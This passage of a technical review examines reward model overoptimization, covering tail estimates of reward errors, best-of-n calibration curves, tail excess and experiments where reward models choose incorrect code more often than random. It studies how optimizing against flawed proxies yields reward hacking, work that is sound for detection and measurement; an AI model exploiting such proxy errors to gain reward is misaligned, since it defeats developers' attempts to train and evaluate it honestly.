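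Pythia's scores on random tokens were approximately normal. Starling's scores on the generated responses were also approximately normal, and their Hill plot did not level off while their exponential quantile plot bent downward. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, one outlier stood out on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere.

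Kwa and colleagues call that Hill plot consistent with a light tail. Taken literally, the estimate of 0.20 implies a power law with α = 5, which is heavy-tailed, but normal scores can give the same value, so the plot isn't enough to tell the two apart. They put more weight on the generated responses, which is reasonable because no one would start training from a policy that emits random tokens.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own responses. Llama would produce that sequence with a log-probability of about −1,340. If a policy used it in a fraction a of its responses and otherwise behaved like Llama, the KL divergence would be roughly

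a·(log a + 1,340),

which is 13.35 nats for a = 1%. The average score would rise by 1% of the difference, or about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.02571, which doesn't match its own figures.) For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could keep only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's responses, and Kwa and colleagues note that selection of this kind would gain far more.

By the rule from the section on KL penalties, this sequence would dominate a tilted policy only if β were below about 0.0014. It therefore does not lead to catastrophic Goodhart. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and according to the paper, a stronger search might still find scores large enough to matter.

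### Newer reward models

Later measurements mostly agree, though none was designed to test for catastrophic Goodhart. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, wanted to use a few samples to predict the best score among many. They took two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem, had a small Llama model complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2. The full distributions were irregular, but the top 20% of scores closely followed the tail of a Gaussian, with R² values of 0.9957 and 0.9989 on the quantile plots. Nine more partial answers showed the same pattern.

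These R² values are weaker evidence than they look, because both axes of a quantile plot are sorted, which makes the correlation high almost regardless of the distributions. Direct calculation gives an R² of about 0.98 even for an exponential tail plotted against the top 20% of a Gaussian. The measured values do favour the Gaussian, but each is based on 1,000 scores, most of them near the threshold and very few in the far tail.

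The study has a clear advantage over the earlier one because each of its samples comes from a single starting point. Kwa and colleagues began each response with five random tokens, so their sample pools scores from many starting points. Pooling can create a heavy tail even when no single starting point produces one. For instance, pooling normal distributions whose variances differ in a particular way produces a Student-t distribution.

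*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model looked roughly normal when pooled across prompts, but had irregular tails of low scores on single prompts. Those low scores don't affect best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring response. The paper cites the central limit theorem to support assuming normality, but that theorem describes the middle of a distribution much better than its far tail.

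*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* covers six newer reward models and has far more data, with 10,000 scored responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Its distribution fits use only Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems. It concludes that the standard extreme-value distributions describe the scores reasonably well. These distributions can have light or heavy tails, so a good fit doesn't show which kind a reward model's scores have.

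*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) is a partial exception. It reports tail estimates for individual prompts, ranging from light to heavy, and uses them to choose a selection rule. However, it first rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1, then measures how densely responses crowd near the top. A "heavy" tail here means many near-maximal scores, so the estimates aren't comparable with ordinary Hill values. According to the paper, the estimates are also noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and scores with several separate peaks can make them unreliable.

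### Three ways to find a tail that isn't there

The most careful study of how such estimates go wrong, *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026), uses toxicity scores rather than reward model scores. Zhou had four open language models continue prompts from a standard toxicity test and scored the continuations with the classifier Detoxify. The study tested whether ξ reveals differences between models that averages miss, but three apparent findings did not hold up.

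In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the 95th-percentile threshold. The standard-error formula gives about 0.26 for the difference between two such estimates, so sampling error could easily produce a difference of 0.28. A goodness-of-fit test had not rejected the pilot fit, since 100 points are compatible with many shapes.

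The next problem was the scoring scale. Detoxify returns a probability p, which can't exceed 1, yet the fits for the four models gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which indicates a very heavy tail. Zhou attributes this to scores piling up near the upper limit. It may also be partly because most of the probabilities were tiny. A small p is nearly equal to e^L, where L = log(p/(1 − p)) is its logit, and exponentiating a light-tailed quantity can produce a power law. After converting the scores to logits, Zhou found ξ between −0.18 and 0 at the 99th percentile. Gaussian scores would also give a slightly negative ξ there, because their tail approaches its limiting shape slowly.

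Kwa and colleagues avoided this problem by using raw, unbounded scores, but it could still affect graders that return probabilities. As with the logarithmic rescaling discussed earlier, the relevant tail is the one on the scale that the developer optimizes.

The last false finding came from the choice of threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. Only one pair counted as different, and only at the 97th percentile, where the two estimates differed by 0.139 and their confidence intervals did not overlap. One of those models' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.17 across thresholds, so a difference of 0.139 at a single threshold was weak evidence that the models differed.

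### Zhou's five checks

Zhou proposes five checks for anyone who claims that two sets of scores differ in tail shape:

1. The average scores must be practically equal. The 95% confidence interval for their difference has to lie within a margin fixed in advance, which was ±0.10 on the logit scale. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small sample would also fail to find one.
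2. The averages of the worst tenth of scores must be practically equal too, here within ±0.20. Otherwise ξ may add nothing to simpler measures of how bad the tail is.
3. Each set must have enough scores above the threshold, with a default minimum of 500.
4. The generalized Pareto distribution must fit those scores, with a p-value above 0.05 on the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the gap between the observed and fitted distributions.
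5. The estimate must be stable. Moving the threshold by two percentile points either way should change ξ by less than 0.05.

A pair that passes all five checks must also have non-overlapping confidence intervals for ξ and estimates that differ by more than 0.10. The first two checks matter only when comparing models, but the other three apply equally to a claim that a single reward model has a heavy tail.

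The sample size comes from the standard error. To detect a difference Δ at the 5% level with 80% power, each set needs at least

k = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

scores above the threshold. For Δ = 0.10 and ξ near zero, that is about 1,570, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Halving the difference to 0.05 quadruples both numbers. Even this is a minimum, because the full pass rule is stricter than the test behind the formula. In Zhou's simulations with 1,500 scores above the threshold, a true difference of 0.15 passed 90% of the time, but one of 0.10 passed less than half the time.

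No pair of models passed every check. Only one pair matched on both the average and the worst tenth of scores, and its two models' estimates of ξ differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. That comparison used the 99th percentile, where 30,000 prompts leave 300 scores per model. This is below the protocol's minimum, so the comparison is weak evidence that the tails are the same. Zhou also concludes only that no difference was detected.

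By these standards, the evidence on reward models rules out only some heavy tails. A threshold at the 95th percentile would leave 800 of the 16,000 Starling scores, giving ξ a standard error of about 0.035. That is small enough to distinguish ξ = 0 from 0.2, but not from 0.03, the value for a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom. Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a generalized Pareto distribution or publish a stability scan like the one in the fifth check. But a tail with 30 degrees of freedom would matter little in practice, because in the earlier two-level example it did no harm until n reached hundreds of thousands.

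### From the tail of U to the tail of X

When the error X is independent of quality V, a light-tailed score U rules out a heavy-tailed X. If c is a constant such that V is above −c at least half the time, then P(U > t) is at least ½·P(X > t + c), so a heavy upper tail in the errors gives the scores a heavy upper tail too.

This argument fails without independence. If the reward model gives ordinary scores to a few disastrously bad responses, its errors on them are enormous even though the scores look unremarkable. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that two heavy tails could cancel in this way, but consider it unusual. A heavy tail in U also doesn't show that the error is heavy-tailed, because the tail may come from V.

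When true reward is a correctness check, errors can be measured more directly, because an incorrect response has V = 0 and its score is therefore its error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting, for each score s, −log of the share of incorrect responses that score above s. The slope of this curve tends to λ from their hazard trichotomy as s grows, so a slope that falls towards zero is a sign of heavy-tailed errors. The method requires correctness labels, and the curve still ends at the highest-scoring incorrect response in the sample.

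No tool can estimate the tail beyond the observed scores without assuming something about its shape. If a fault never appears among 16,000 responses, its true frequency could still be as high as about 1 in 5,300 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the fault would appear nearly 190 times in a training run that draws a million responses. Fitting a smooth curve to the observed scores doesn't help if the fault has a separate cause, such as a strange string that triggers a huge score.

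Finally, we can't tell from a light tail whether error depends on quality. In the earlier two-group example, the pooled scores have a ξ of zero, but best-of-n still fails at large n because the incorrect responses' scores are more spread out. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports that, in real scores, incorrect responses often had the larger variance, although correct ones scored higher on average.

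## Measuring how error varies with true quality

Testing whether errors depend on quality requires proxy scores and an outside measure of quality, such as a correctness check, human ratings or a stronger reward model. It also requires many responses to each prompt, because selection only compares responses to the same prompt.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how misleading data pooled across prompts can be. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Across all responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference quality labels. Within prompts the correlation was only 0.27, and picking the top-scoring response achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Most of the variation in both scores and labels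 was between prompts, and that variation doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

Ties were another problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and 67% of the pairs Landesberg compared were tied. The simplest way to handle ties is to give every response in a tied group the group's average true reward, which is the expected result of breaking ties at random.

### The calibration curve

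Rank the base policy's responses to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, averaged over prompts. A response at percentile u wins best-of-n if the other n − 1 responses all rank below it, which has probability u^(n − 1). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so

expected true reward of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n − 1) du.

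*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) and work by Gui and colleagues both build on this identity. At n = 64, about half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile, so the top of the curve matters far more than the rest. The identity also lets a researcher label one pool of responses and use it to calculate best-of-n performance for every n up to the size of the pool.

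Gui and colleagues also work out what one more sample adds:

change from n to n + 1 = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n responses all rank below u and the new one ranks above it. In that case the new response ranks highest, and the change in true reward includes the change in Q at u. Since the factor is never negative, an extra sample can lower expected true reward only if Q falls somewhere. The factor is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of the hundredth sample depends mostly on how Q changes near the 99th percentile.

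Their shape-transfer theorem shows that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than the calibration curve Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, expected true reward also has at most one peak, and a developer can stop at the first n where another sample doesn't help. Q can have more turning points than the best-of-n curve, because a small dip in Q may be too weak to make the best-of-n curve turn.

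Khalaf and colleagues make the stronger claim that expected true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point whenever true reward is bounded. This fails for some calibration curves. Suppose Q is 0.2 below the 30th percentile, 0.7 from there to the 90th, 0.2 from there to the 99.9th and 0.7 above that. Expected true reward peaks at 0.56 for n = 2, falls to about 0.23 for n = 45 and rises to 0.70 for n = 5,000. A developer who assumed a single peak would stop at n = 2 and miss the later rise.

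### Tail excess

Gui and colleagues summarize the top of the curve with the tail excess, which is the average true reward of the highest-scoring responses minus the average of all responses. For responses above percentile τ, it is

(1/(1 − τ))·∫ from τ to 1 of (Q(u) − E[V]) du.

A negative tail excess means that the top-scoring responses are worse on average than a random pick. If error is independent of quality, selecting for high scores can't lower average quality below the base level, so a clearly negative value is evidence of quality-dependent error, whatever scale the scores use.

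A positive value is less informative, because true reward can be well past its peak and still above the base average, so it helps to calculate the tail excess for several widths. In the two-level example with Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom), the excess is +0.24 for the top 13% of responses, +0.15 for the top 1.1% and +0.04 for the top 0.015%. It shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. In the two-group example, where the errors are Gaussian but incorrect responses have twice the spread, the excess is +0.12 for the top 40%, zero for the top 16% and −0.44 for the top 1.2%.

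### Comparing the scores of good and bad responses

The calibration curve shows where selection fails. To find out why, a researcher can compare the distributions of error at different levels of true quality.

When true reward is a correctness check, comparing the reward model's scores for correct and incorrect responses can show how error varies with quality, once any constant offset is removed from each prompt's scores. If the errors are independent of quality, one score distribution is a shifted copy of the other. The size of the shift isn't evidence either way, because a 0-or-1 check doesn't specify how many points higher a correct response should score. A difference in spread is evidence that the errors depend on quality, at least on the score scale used. Equal standard deviations don't establish independence, because the tails may still differ.

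A researcher can compare the tails by adding a curve for correct responses to the log-survival plot from the previous section, which shows −log of the share of incorrect responses that score above each s. If errors are independent, the curve for correct responses is the curve for incorrect responses shifted right by a constant distance, and the slope of the incorrect curve shows the type of tail. With Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom), that slope falls from about 0.55 at a score of 5 to 0.15 at a score of 20.

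If quality-dependent errors give the worst responses the highest scores, the two curves cross. In the two-group example, they cross at a score of 2, which 16% of each group exceeds. Above a score of 4, there are 0.13% of correct responses and 2.3% of incorrect ones.

Gui and colleagues relate these distributions exactly to the calibration curve. At any score, the log odds that a response is correct equal the base log odds plus log(p₁/p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the score densities of correct and incorrect responses. This formula requires no assumptions about the errors. It also explains why pooled scores can't distinguish quality-dependent errors from independent heavy-tailed ones, because pooling hides whether the high scores come from correct or incorrect responses.

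### Recomputing the covariance as optimization increases

For training with a KL penalty, the relevant quantity is the covariance of true and proxy reward under the tilted policy. When it is negative, true reward falls as β decreases, by the covariance condition. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a similar sign test for a fixed decision rule whose input distribution is tilted.

A researcher can estimate the covariance without training anything. They sample responses from the base policy, weight each by exp(U/β), normalize the weights to sum to one within each prompt, and calculate the weighted covariance of U and V. Repeating this with progressively smaller β shows how the covariance changes as the policy is tilted further. If the errors are independent, the true covariance is never negative at any β for which the tilted policy exists.

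The estimate becomes unreliable when a few responses have most of the weight. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each response's weight. If it is close to 1, the estimate depends almost entirely on the top-scoring response. This happens quickly with heavy-tailed scores, and a single incorrect response with a huge score can then make the estimated covariance negative even if the errors are independent.

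Khalaf and colleagues use percentiles instead of raw scores, which prevents one huge score from dominating. True reward then peaks where its covariance with the percentile, recalculated at the current strength of selection, reaches zero. But this covariance doesn't distinguish quality-dependent error from independent heavy-tailed error. Under independent heavy-tailed error, the calibration curve eventually falls, so the covariance becomes negative too.

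### Errors that every reward model shares

Comparing several reward models with each other can't replace the outside measure, because it can't reveal an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose three reward models each give a response a score of 8. Its true quality could be 8, with no error, or 3, with each model overrating it by 5. In general, adding any function of the response to its true quality and subtracting the same function from every model's error leaves every score unchanged, so no calculation that uses only the scores can detect the difference.

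Disagreement between models doesn't measure the errors they share. Suppose J models share an error c, and each also has its own independent error with variance s². The error of the average score has variance Var(c) + s²/J, while the expected disagreement is s²·(J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on c. If all the models overrate confident wrong answers, they can agree closely on scores that are too high.

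### When the outside measure is noisy

An outside measure of quality also has errors. Let M be the measured quality, equal to V plus independent noise with variance τ². Subtracting M from the proxy score gives X minus the noise, so the estimated error has variance Var(X) + τ². The same noise enters the estimated error of every reward model, so it looks just like an error the models share.

Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two independent measures, M₁ and M₂. They calculate the error twice, as U − M₁ and U − M₂, and take the covariance of the two results. The noise terms cancel on average, leaving

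Cov(U − M₁, U − M₂) = Var(X).

In a simulation of four reward models, their average score had a true error variance of 0.625. With noise of variance 1, a single measure gave an estimate of 1.626, and the two-measure method gave 0.623.

The correction requires the noise in each measure to be unrelated to the noise in the other and to the reward model's errors. If both measures score long answers too high, part of the false variance remains. If the reward model does too, subtraction can hide some of its real error. A 0-or-1 check can't fully meet this requirement, because its mistakes always lower the score of a correct response and raise the score of an incorrect one.

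Real measures can be far from this ideal. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families as measures of quality. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor measure on the open-ended prompts. The variance estimates were also imprecise. With 80 pairs of responses to mathematics problems, the margin added for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variances were typically about 0.017. Afrin and Shihab estimate that they would need about 100,000 pairs to make the margin as small as those variances.

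### A false negative correlation

Noise causes a different problem when a researcher subtracts measured quality from the proxy score and then correlates the result with the same measured quality. If M is too high for a response, the estimated error U − M is too low by the same amount. The result is

Cov(U − M, M) = Cov(X, V) − τ².

Suppose true quality, error and noise are independent and each has variance 1. The correlation between error and quality is then zero, but the calculation gives −0.5, which would wrongly suggest that worse responses have higher errors.

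Medical researchers call this mathematical coupling. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes drug trials in which blood pressure seemed to fall most in patients who started with the highest readings, a pattern that disappeared under more suitable analyses. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* warns of the same mistake in studies of brain stimulation.

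With two independent measures, a researcher can subtract one from U and compare the difference with the other. The covariance is then correct on average, although Chiolero and colleagues note that noise still biases the correlation towards zero. If only one measure is available but its noise variance is known, Blomqvist's method can correct the slope b from a linear regression of U − M on M. The corrected slope is (b + k)/(1 − k), where k is the fraction of M's variance due to noise. In the example, b is −0.5 and k is 0.5, so the corrected slope is zero, which matches the true slope.

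It is often simpler not to estimate the error by subtraction. If the noise in M is independent of the proxy score, Cov(U, M) equals Cov(U, V), whose sign determines whether optimization raises or lowers true reward. Such noise also averages out of the calibration curve and the tail excess. All three are therefore safer starting points than an estimate of the error, though none can correct for a bias that the reward model and the outside measure share.

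### What a finite pool can't show

The earlier limit on the effect of rare faults has a counterpart for any defect at the top of the calibration curve. If two curves are identical except in the top fraction δ of scores, and true reward lies between 0 and 1, Gui and colleagues prove that expected true reward under best-of-n can differ between them by at most

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is no more than n·δ.

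A defect in the top fraction δ of scores therefore barely changes accuracy until n gets close to 1/δ. If δ is one in 10,000, the defect can change accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points at n = 32, but by up to 63 points at n = 10,000.

This limit also matters for reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further from the base policy than best-of-n does on a typical pool. Choosing the best of 256 responses produces a KL divergence of only about 4.5 nats.

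### A test procedure with a worked example

Suppose a developer draws eight responses to each of 400 programming prompts and runs unit tests on them. For simplicity, assume that the same set of eight scores occurs for every prompt.

| Rank (8 is highest) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Share correct | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 70% | 50% | 35% |

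1. **Check the quality measure.** People re-mark a random sample of responses, with extra ones from the top rank. If the tests wrongly rejected about a third of the correct top-ranked programs and made no other mistakes, real accuracy at the top would be no worse than average. Suppose the re-marking finds nothing close to that.

2. **Look for a turn in the calibration curve.** Accuracy rises to 75% at rank 5 and falls to 35% at rank 8, so best-of-n may decline. If the curve only rose, the developer would have no evidence of overoptimization for n up to 8.

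3. **Calculate the best-of-n curve.** With K responses in the pool, the best of n drawn without replacement has rank j with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging accuracy with these weights gives 50% at n = 1, 54.5% at n = 2, 47% at n = 4 and 35% at n = 8.

4. **Calculate the tail excess at several widths.** It is +7.5 percentage points for the top half, −7.5 for the top quarter and −15 for the top eighth. To measure the uncertainty, the developer resamples whole prompts, because responses to one prompt aren't independent evidence. If correctness at different ranks is unrelated, the 95% interval for the top eighth is about −19 to −11 points. This rules out purely independent error. If the tail excess had stayed positive while shrinking towards zero, both explanations would remain possible and the next step would matter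 more.

5. **Compare correct and incorrect responses.** Their scores have standard deviations of 1.9 and 2.6. A score of at least 2 is slightly more common among correct responses (39% against 36%), but a score of 4 is much more common among incorrect ones (16% against 9%), so the log-survival curves cross. The curve for incorrect responses flattens slightly up to a score of 1 and then steepens, so the top scores show no sign of a heavy tail, though eight distinct scores are too few to rule one out.

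6. **Recalculate the covariance as β falls.** It is +0.16 under the base policy, about zero at β = 4.9 and −0.12 at β = 2. The tilted policy's accuracy peaks at 51.6% and is down to 49.3% at β = 2. The effective sample size at β = 2 is still about four of the eight responses per prompt, so no single response dominates.

7. **Confirm the result on other prompts.** The developer picked n = 2 after seeing the data, which makes its advantage look larger than it is. Gui and colleagues avoid this by choosing n on one half of the prompts and measuring the benefit on the other half, then swapping the halves.

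8. **Report the range tested.** This pool can't show what happens to best-of-n beyond n = 8. If one response in 10,000 has a huge, unearned score, there is a 73% chance that none of the 3,200 responses in the sample is affected.

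## What experiments on reward models show

The clearest experimental evidence for quality-dependent error comes from code generation, where some reward models pick correct programs less often than random selection would. The clean examples of independent heavy-tailed error all come from simulations.

### Simulations with known errors

Gui and colleagues checked their theory in 162 simulated settings. They combined three distributions of true reward (uniform, normal, and an even split between correct and incorrect) with nine kinds of error and six correlations between proxy and true reward. In each setting they ran best-of-n up to n = 512 on 20,000 sets of responses. They counted a decline only if the 95% interval for the drop from the peak to n = 512 lay above zero.

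With uniform true reward, Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations. Gaussian errors of constant spread never produced one under any of the three true-reward distributions. Student-t errors with 10 or 30 degrees of freedom gave no clear decline with uniform true reward, although in theory selection must eventually lose its benefit. The return to the base average is governed by the factor n^(−1/ν), where ν is the degrees of freedom. At n = 512, this factor is still 0.81 for 30 degrees of freedom, compared with 0.08 for 2.5.

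A more accurate proxy delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and cut the fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the fall was 0.02 standard deviations.

The earlier examples of Gaussian errors with unequal spread came from another 12 settings. In at least one of them selection became worse than a random pick, and in another it declined even though the proxy had a rank accuracy of 83%. (Rank accuracy is how often a reward model scores a correct or better response above a worse one.)

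These simulations confirm the mathematics. They can't show which errors real reward models make, because Gui and colleagues chose the errors themselves.

### Code selection that is worse than random

Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five tasks from PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. Of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, only six, all on MBPP+, had a negative tail excess, measured on the top four of the 32 responses.

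| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top eighth (points) | Best n | Fall in accuracy from best n to n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |

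Where accuracy is highest at n = 1, the whole fall takes it below the base policy's accuracy. Independent error can't cause that, however heavy its tail, so these results point to quality-dependent error. The evidence is strong for Starling-7B (95% interval 12.8 to 20.2 points), InternLM2-7B (13.2 to 21.3) and Nemotron-340B (3.0 to 11.9). The result for InternLM2-1.8B isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairings tested.

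Pooling the prompts doesn't weaken this argument. If error were independent of quality within every prompt, selection would on average help or do nothing on each prompt, so the overall average couldn't fall. Faulty unit tests could explain Starling's result instead, but only if they wrongly rejected about one in six of the programs Starling selected, on top of whatever share of ordinary programs they wrongly reject.

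The rank accuracies support the same conclusion. If the errors on correct and incorrect responses come from the same distribution, the correct response should score higher at least half the time, because it starts with an advantage and the errors favour neither side. Four of the six reward models fell below 50%. They scored incorrect programs above correct ones in ordinary comparisons, not just at the extreme top of the range, and even n = 2 made results worse. This differs from the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found.

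Eurus-7B is the only one of the 65 pairings with a statistically clear rise and fall. Its rank accuracy limits the gain at n = 2 to roughly 2 points, so it probably ended about 4 points below its base accuracy. But the interval for its fall is 1.8 to 10.0 points, so this estimate is much less certain than the result for Starling.

The problem also depends on which language model wrote the programs. In all six pairings, the top-scoring programs are better than average for some of the four language models and worse than average for others. These results do not rule out heavy tails as an additional problem, because 32 responses per prompt are too few to estimate a tail.

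In the other 59 pairings, the top eighth of responses were correct at least as often as average. The reward models' errors in these pairings could still depend on quality, either harmlessly or in a way that would matter only beyond n = 32.

### Which measurements flag the failures

Gui and colleagues also tested whether a developer could have predicted these failures. They used the split-half method described earlier and chose a smaller n only if the top-scoring responses in the first half were worse than average. A smaller n clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

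The experiments compared three warning signs by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the smaller n helped gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Warning sign | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

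Only the third doesn't need correctness labels. Its failure is some evidence against heavy tails as the cause, because when huge errors cause failures, the top scores should tend to be widely spread. I wouldn't put much weight on this evidence, since there were only nine positive cases and 32 responses per prompt.

Rank accuracy did nearly as well as tail excess because every failing reward model was also poor at ordinary comparisons. The troubling case from the simulations, a reward model that ranks well overall but is unreliable at the highest scores, did not appear in these pools.

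On the six failing pairings, using the smaller n instead of n = 32 raised accuracy by 9.2 points. Choosing at random among all 32 responses, with higher-ranked ones more likely to be picked, gave the same gain after tuning on labelled data. For four of the reward models, the best n was 1, which means not using the reward model.

### A failure that came from the input format

In a more controlled experiment, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). Four newer reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without. With the question included, none of the eight curves (one per reward model and dataset) clearly declined up to n = 256.

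Without the question, accuracy fell in one of the eight cases. The Tulu-3 8B reward model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256. The shortfall in its top 1% of answers, mentioned earlier, has a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.8 points, which excludes zero, so this is also evidence of quality-dependent error.

Removing the question also moved the answer from the assistant's message to the user's, so the result could reflect the unfamiliar role as well as the missing question. Gui and colleagues therefore ran two more versions that kept the normal roles. One replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", and the other paired each answer with a question from a different problem.

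| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% (points) | Fall from peak to n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 0.5 (not significant) |
| Answer alone, in the user's role | 58.1% | −3.1 | 6.0 |
| Question masked, normal roles | 69.8% | +4.9 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Wrong question, normal roles | 61.3% | +2.3 | 1.0 (not significant) |

Hiding the question while keeping the roles did little damage, so the missing information can't explain the failure by itself. The change of role probably contributed. A formatting choice unrelated to the answers can therefore make a reward model's errors quality-dependent.

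The wrong-question test on Skywork Qwen3-4B is harder to interpret. Its tail excess fell from +8.4 points to +0.5. Accuracy peaked at n = 8 and then dropped by 2.3 points, which was not significant. A return to roughly the base level is expected under independent heavy-tailed error, but quality-dependent error can also produce it.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

Larger pools of answers can show what happens well beyond n = 256. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, by Taro Yano and colleagues, uses a dataset of 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, with scores from six reward models.

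In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score but incorrect answers had a wider spread of scores. This is a sign of quality-dependent error. If the scores were Gaussian, best-of-n would eventually fail on most problems.

Average accuracy nevertheless kept improving. For the four reward models with published figures, it rose from 31–33% at n = 32 to 34–39% at n = 8,192. One reason may be that the turning points lie at even larger n. It may also be that unusually low scores raise the variance but don't help a wrong answer get selected. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail for all six reward models.

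Yano and colleagues also separated out the problems on which accuracy declined. On these, accuracy with Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 15.8% at n = 32 to 3.7% at n = 8,192. The averages over all problems are better evidence, because these problems were chosen because accuracy declined on them. At n = 8,192, selection from a pool of 10,000 answers returns the top-scoring one more than half the time. Even if that answer were correct on 90% of problems, accuracy would seem to collapse on the other 10% because the top-scoring answer was wrong.

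They then tested a stopping rule based on unequal spread. The rule fits two overlapping Gaussians to a problem's scores, treats the one with the lower mean as the incorrect answers, and stops sampling when that one is wider and the estimated turning point has passed. On the declining problems, the rule recovered between 29% and 44% of the accuracy lost between n = 32 and n = 8,192. Across all problems, it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points for three reward models and raised it by 0.7 points for the fourth, while using 21% to 32% fewer samples. Unequal spread may explain part of the decline, but the test is indirect because the rule has no correctness labels and can mistake one group for the other.

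The distribution fits suggest that the scores of incorrect answers from four Skywork models depart from normality mostly because they are skewed. A normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in 9% to 45% of cases, and a Student-t distribution, which allows heavy tails, passed in 9% to 48%. A skewed normal distribution, which is still light-tailed, passed in 41% to 67%. However, these fits cover the whole distribution, and rare errors far out in the tail would barely affect them.

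### Too little comparison data

A reward model can also run out of useful information. Aouad and colleagues start from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

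σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit is the familiar one on KL divergence. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. About 2pM of those responses are relevant, so at best the developer gets the largest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

One experiment repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on these labels. Each proxy then selected responses to 128 new prompts by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, and the highest gold reward it reached was recorded. A curve of the form a + b·√(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, or about 0.95 to 0.96 when noise was added to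 the labels. The tilted policy gave almost identical results.

The exact form is less certain than it appears from those numbers. Plain log M fitted about as well as the square root for the smallest proxy (0.990 against 0.992), although the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger ones. The Gaussian assumption is also only approximate, since gold rewards were skewed towards low values in four examined prompts.

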